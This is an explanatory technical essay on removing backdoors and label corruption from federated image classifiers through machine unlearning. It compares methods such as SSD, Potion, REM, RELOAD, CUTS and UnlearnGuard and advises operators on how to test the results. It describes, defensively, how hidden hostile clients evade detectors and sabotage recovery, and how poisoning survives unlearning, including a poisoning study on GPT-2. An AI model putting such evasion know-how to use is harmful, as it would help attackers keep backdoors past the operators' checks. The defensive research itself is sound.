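In a federation of 100 clients with 500 images each, 100 images are a fifth of one client's data. This does not mean that one missed client always restores a backdoor, because the server averages its update with many honest ones. However, the client can enlarge its update to counter this dilution. Goel and colleagues assume that the known images are a random sample of the bad ones, but the clients that a detector misses are not a random sample, because they look most like honest clients.

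One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of the bad images. SSD does no further training, so the remaining bad images cannot bring the backdoor back. It estimates how important each parameter is for the known bad examples, $I_f$, and for the training data as a whole, $I$. If $I_f$ is more than $a$ times $I$, it multiplies the parameter by

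$$\min\left(\frac{\lambda I}{I_f},\,1\right)$$

where $a$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a parameter with importance 50 for the bad examples and 1 overall shrinks to 2% of its value. A parameter that matters equally for both stays as it is.

SSD did not help at all on the confusion test. Goel and colleagues suggest that a few parameters carry a backdoor, whereas confusion between two classes is spread over many. The importance ratios fit this explanation, since some reached about 800 for the backdoor but none reached 200 for the confusion. Removing the backdoor with SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the other methods changed it by less than one point.

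### What later methods changed

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, kept SSD's approach but tried to reduce the damage, much of which they traced to bad estimates of $I$. If a parameter's true importance is 0.1 overall and 0.5 for the bad examples, the ratio is 5. If the overall importance is wrongly estimated as 0.001, the ratio becomes 500 and SSD shrinks a parameter that the model needs. Potion calculates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values. It then dampens more and more parameters until the model stops giving the attacker's label to the known bad examples, so the operator can tell when to stop without knowing how many bad examples are still hidden.

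In tests where the developer knew of anywhere from one to all of the bad images, Potion healed 93.7% of the backdoor on average, SSD 83.4% and retraining 40.7%. Healing means that the model gives the correct label despite the trigger. Potion lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and SSD lowered it by 5.7.

Potion is much less useful for other kinds of corruption. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain this by regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. A backdoor is highly regular, because a model can learn from a few images that the patch means class zero and apply that rule to every image with it. Random label errors have low regularity. The model memorises each one separately, so a missed error mostly affects that image. Swapped classes lie in between. Missing a few corrupted clients is therefore most dangerous when they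 have planted a backdoor.

Their method, REM, lets the hidden bad examples teach the model again but confines the lesson to a part that it can throw away:

1. It adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
2. It pushes the original part of the network away from the wrong labels of the known bad examples, which also lowers its general accuracy.
3. It trains the enlarged network on all the data. Each example passes through the original part and through its own random selection of the new neurons, except that the known bad examples all share one selection. The corruption tends to collect there.
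4. It deletes the new neurons.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images. The results are averaged over three types of corruption (random label errors, swapped classes and a backdoor) and over cases where between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images had been identified.

| Method | Corrupted images given their correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
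| Retraining without the known bad images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Results vary a lot around these averages, but REM seems to be the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of corruption to expect. In a federation, step 3 would have to run on the clients' devices, because only the clients have the data. A hostile client that the detector missed could ignore the instructions and train the original part of the network.

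Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, propose RELOAD, which does not need the bad examples. It saves the total gradient at the end of training and subtracts the gradient of the retained data to get the gradient of the removed data. It moves the weights one step along that gradient, which raises the loss on the removed data. It then resets the weights most closely tied to the removed data and trains on the retained data. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it restored high accuracy on the affected images even when the developer had identified only ten. This result is surprising because the final training still included the other 90, so the test is worth repeating independently. On CIFAR-100, an older method, BadT, did better but needed much more computation.

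RELOAD's subtraction could suit federations that use secure aggregation, where the server sees only the sum of the updates. The server would save the total and later ask the retained clients for the sum of their updates alone. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

In *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025), the developer has neither the original training data nor a list of bad examples. The method, CUTS, briefly trains the corrupted model on a small proxy dataset in order to strengthen the corruption, and then moves the weights the opposite way:

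$$w' = w - \lambda\,(w_{\text{proxy}} - w)$$

If the extra training moves a weight from 2.0 to 2.1 and $\lambda$ is 5, the corrected weight is 1.5. Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to label errors. A federated server never holds the training data, so this set-up is closer to its situation than the others are. The server would still need a suitable proxy dataset, such as scans that a specialist has found to carry the swapped codes.

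Nobody appears to have repeated Goel and colleagues' test in a federation, with a fixed group of corrupted clients, a known share of that group that rises in steps, and both a backdoor and a label swap. FedUP, by Romandini and colleagues, and FAUN, from *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, start from clients that a detector has already identified.

### Clients that wait for unlearning to begin

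Some hostile clients train honestly and interfere only during unlearning, so detectors find nothing wrong with their training updates. FedRecover estimates most of the retained clients' updates from stored ones but still needs real updates in some rounds. Wang and colleagues show that hostile clients can use those rounds to keep the recovered model close to the poisoned one.

The paper's experiment used MNIST with 100 clients. Twenty attacked during training, and the server removed them all. Of the remaining 80, 16 then interfered with recovery, so the attacker controlled 36% of the original clients. The table gives the error rates after a Trim attack during training, including those of the paper's own method, UnlearnGuard.

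| Rule for combining updates | FedRecover, no interference | FedRecover, interference | UnlearnGuard-Dist, interference | UnlearnGuard-Dir, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 5% | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Median | 11% | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| Trimmed mean | 15% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

Even when the attackers had to guess which rule the server used, FedRecover's error rates were between 22% and 38%. FedRecover's error rate rose from 12% to 89% as the share of hostile clients during recovery rose from 5% to 50%.

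Interference is harder to notice when the original attack was a backdoor. With plain averaging, the model that FedRecover produced had an error rate of only 4% but an attack success rate of 98%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

Retraining from scratch requires real updates from the retained clients in every round, so it gives hidden attackers more chances to interfere than FedRecover does. Wang and colleagues report retraining results only for the case without interference.

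### How UnlearnGuard checks its estimates

UnlearnGuard estimates each retained client's update in the same way as FedRecover, but asks for real updates only in the first few rounds and when an estimate fails a check. One version, UnlearnGuard-Dist, uses the distance check described earlier. If $\tilde g^u$ are the client's stored updates in the window, the server accepts the estimate $\hat g$ when

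$$\max_u \|\hat g - \tilde g^u\| \le \max_{u,v}\|\tilde g^u - \tilde g^v\|$$

Suppose a client's stored updates for one parameter were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, so the largest gap between any two is 0.3. An estimate of 1.1 passes because it is within 0.2 of all of them. An estimate of 1.5 fails, and the server asks the client for a real update.

This check can accept a small update that points the wrong way. For example, the stored updates (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) are 0.42 apart. An estimate of (−0.1, 0) is 0.40 from the first and 0.32 from the second, so it passes even though it points in the opposite direction to the first.

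UnlearnGuard-Dir is meant to fix this by comparing directions. The paper prints its condition as

$$\max_u \cos(\hat g, \tilde g^u) \le \max_{u,v}\cos(\tilde g^u, \tilde g^v)$$

This looks like the distance condition with cosines in place of distances. Because a high cosine means agreement and a large distance means disagreement, the inequality has the opposite effect. For the stored updates (1, 0.1), (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.3), the highest cosine between two different updates is 0.995.

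- The estimate (−1, −0.2) points the opposite way. Its highest cosine with a stored update is −0.992, so the server accepts it.
- The estimate (1, 0.2) equals one of the stored updates. Its highest cosine is 1, so the server rejects it.

The next step makes the first error worse, because the server rescales every accepted estimate to the median length of the stored updates. If the formula also allows $u = v$, the right-hand side is always 1 and the server never rejects anything. A version that does what the text describes would be

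$$\min_u \cos(\hat g, \tilde g^u) \ge \min_{u,v}\cos(\tilde g^u, \tilde g^v)$$

In the example, the lowest cosine among the stored updates is 0.975. The estimate pointing in the opposite direction scores −1 and fails, while the estimate (1, 0.2) scores 0.992 and passes.

The good results for UnlearnGuard-Dir suggest that the code differs from the printed formula. But the method could also do well if the check accepted everything, because the server would then never ask for real updates after the first few rounds, and that alone would shut out most interference. Running the method without any check would show how much the check contributes.

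Both checks examine the server's estimates, not the real updates that clients send in the opening rounds or when an estimate fails, so hostile clients can still interfere at those points. They did little harm in the tests. Even when the attackers knew the filtering rule, error rates were 5% to 8% for UnlearnGuard-Dir and 6% to 16% for UnlearnGuard-Dist.

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model and a retrained one. After many rounds, it approaches

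$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}} \approx \frac{2M}{\mu}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $M$ bounds the error of the estimates, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves in its flattest direction. If $M$ is 0.1 and $\mu$ is 0.01, the models can be 20 apart, which is not very reassuring. The theorem also assumes that the detector caught every malicious client during training, so it doesn't cover the hidden attackers that UnlearnGuard is meant to stop. A strongly convex loss, which the proof needs, is not realistic for a neural network either.

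With any of these methods, an operator can keep scoring the retained clients during unlearning as a simple precaution. If a client's real updates suddenly differ from those predicted from its own history, the server can quarantine that client and restart the recovery.

### When a complete list is not enough

Unlearning can fail even if the operator has found all the corrupted data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and GPT-2, a small language model. Each method had access to every poisoned example and a tenth of the computation used for the original training. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

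In their test of an attack that lowers general accuracy, a model trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,250 poisoned images reached 69.6% accuracy. Continuing to train it on the clean data raised this to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But the same method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even though general accuracy was good. A federation that quarantines a client and continues training is doing much the same thing, so good general accuracy could mislead it into thinking the corruption is gone.

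Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why corruption can remain after a repair. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair doesn't fully reverse the change. They also move it in directions that clean examples barely affect, so more training on clean data does little to correct that shift. Experiments on simple models supported both explanations.

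*MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods, also assumed that the developer had identified all the poisoned data. The methods' success varied considerably with the type and size of the attack. For example, one method, PGU, maintained test accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

### What to measure before releasing the model

**Accuracy, overall and for each class.** Suppose unlearning only half repairs the clinic's error, and the model still gives the wrong code to 10% of scans in each of the two affected classes. In a balanced test with ten classes, overall accuracy falls by only two points, which is easy to overlook. Counting how often the model confuses the two classes shows the problem.

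The operator needs enough test examples per class to see such changes. With $n$ examples and true accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 90% accuracy, that is 3 percentage points for 100 examples and about 1 point for 1,000. A drop of five points in a rare class with 100 test scans could therefore be due to chance.

Choosing an unlearning method's settings by overall accuracy has the same weakness, because it can favour a setting that leaves the corruption in place. Goel and colleagues instead give equal weight to validation accuracy and the share of known bad examples on which the model's answer changes. A changed answer may still be wrong, so counting correct answers is better if the operator can get correct labels for those examples.

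If the trigger is known, the operator can measure the attack success rate by adding the trigger to clean test images and counting how often the model gives the attacker's label. The test should leave out images that truly belong to the attacker's target class, since otherwise a clean ten-class model would score about 10%. The operator should compare the result with a clean model's rate on the same images, because ordinary mistakes also produce the attacker's label. If the clean model gives that label to 10 of 1,000 images and the repaired one to 12, the difference is too small to show that the backdoor remains.

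Another useful measure is how many triggered images the model labels correctly. An unlearning method that makes the model guess at random on triggered images would achieve a low attack success rate, but the model would still be unusable on those images. Some methods do this deliberately, which is one reason BadT performed badly in tests by Goel and colleagues.

Operators can test an unlearning method by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the corrupted data. Anyone who already had a full retrained model would use it, so this comparison belongs in a trial on a smaller model or dataset, before choosing a method. Comparing the models' predictions, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is more useful than comparing their weights, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points usually end up with very different weights even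 if they behave alike.

The operator should retrain twice with different random starting points to see how much two clean models normally differ. If their divergence is 0.05, an unlearned model with a divergence of 0.06 from each is about as close as one can expect, while a model at 0.30 still differs noticeably.

If the detector missed a corrupted client, a model retrained without the flagged clients is corrupted too. An unlearned model can then match it almost perfectly and still contain the backdoor. The distance between the two models measures whether the method removed the flagged clients, so it cannot show whether the detector missed any.

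In the federation where the server flagged 18 of 20 corrupted clients and 7 of 80 honest ones, removing the flagged clients leaves 75, two of them corrupted. If a second, independent detector checks these 75, catching 90% of corrupted clients and flagging 10% of honest ones, it flags on average 1.8 corrupted clients and 7.3 honest ones, so only about 20% of its flags are correct. There is also a 19% chance that it misses at least one of the two corrupted clients. Rerunning the original detector on the same updates would only give the same scores.

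The operator can use the clients already caught to find others, either by looking for retained clients with similar updates or by checking the per-class losses for other clients that confuse the same two codes. Goel and colleagues warn that using known bad examples to find others may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle, the data have many dimensions and the known set is small. In their backdoor test, a developer would have at most 500 known images with 3,072 values each.

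If the original failure persists after unlearning, the operator can trace it again using only the retained clients' records. A client that seemed less responsible than the removed ones may now have the highest influence score.

Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend testing an unlearning method by deliberately poisoning a training set, training on it, unlearning the poison and measuring what remains. An operator could run this test on public data with simulated clients, and would then know the trigger and every corrupted client. The test should include at least a backdoor and a label swap, because success against one attack did not carry over to others. It should also omit one or two corrupted clients from the list used for unlearning, because a detector would probably miss some.

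The rehearsal can include a more sensitive test from the same paper. The operator adds a different pattern of faint random noise, $\xi_z$, to each of several training images and saves the patterns. After unlearning those images, the operator calculates for each one

$$I_z = \frac{g_z \cdot \xi_z}{\varepsilon\,\|g_z\|}$$

where $g_z$ shows how the model's loss responds to small changes in the original image, and $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept nothing of the patterns, these values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 images, the standard error of the average is 0.05, so an average of 0.2 would be clear evidence that something remains.

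The usual alternative is a membership inference test, which uses a model's loss on an example to infer whether the model trained on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most unlearning methods did well on membership inference, but the noise test found traces of the data after every method. An operator who relied on membership inference alone could therefore wrongly conclude that unlearning had worked.

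### If nobody knows the trigger

Without the trigger, the operator cannot measure the attack success rate, and the other checks only partly replace it. High accuracy is almost no evidence that a backdoor is gone, since the FedRecover model had a 4% error rate and a working backdoor. A successful rehearsal shows that the method can remove a backdoor like the one rehearsed, but the real attacker may have planted a different kind.

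One option is to search for the trigger. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that many defences against poisoning try to reconstruct it from clean data. For each label, they generally look for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to most clean images. If changing ten pixels is enough for one label while every other label needs several hundred, the first label is suspicious. Repeating the search after unlearning shows whether such a small change still works.

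Finding no trigger does not prove that the model is clean, because a search detects only the kinds of trigger it is designed to find. A search for small patches could miss a faint pattern spread over the whole image. It would also miss attacks that use no trigger, such as labelling unripe bananas as cucumbers. Some targeted attacks aim to make the model misclassify only one or a few particular images, and only the attacker knows which ones to test. The server may also have no clean data for the search, since federated learning is often used because the server lacks data.

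The operator then has to rely on indirect evidence about the clients. Suppose unlearning removed 18 clients and an independent review of the other 82 found nothing. A surviving backdoor is now less likely, but its probability depends on how often the review misses a hostile client, which is hard to measure for an attack nobody has seen. In a small federation of hospitals, the operator could reduce this uncertainty by retraining only with clients whose labels an outside specialist has spot-checked and whose software someone has inspected. The operator of a keyboard app can't check phones this way and would have to keep watching for suspicious inputs after release.
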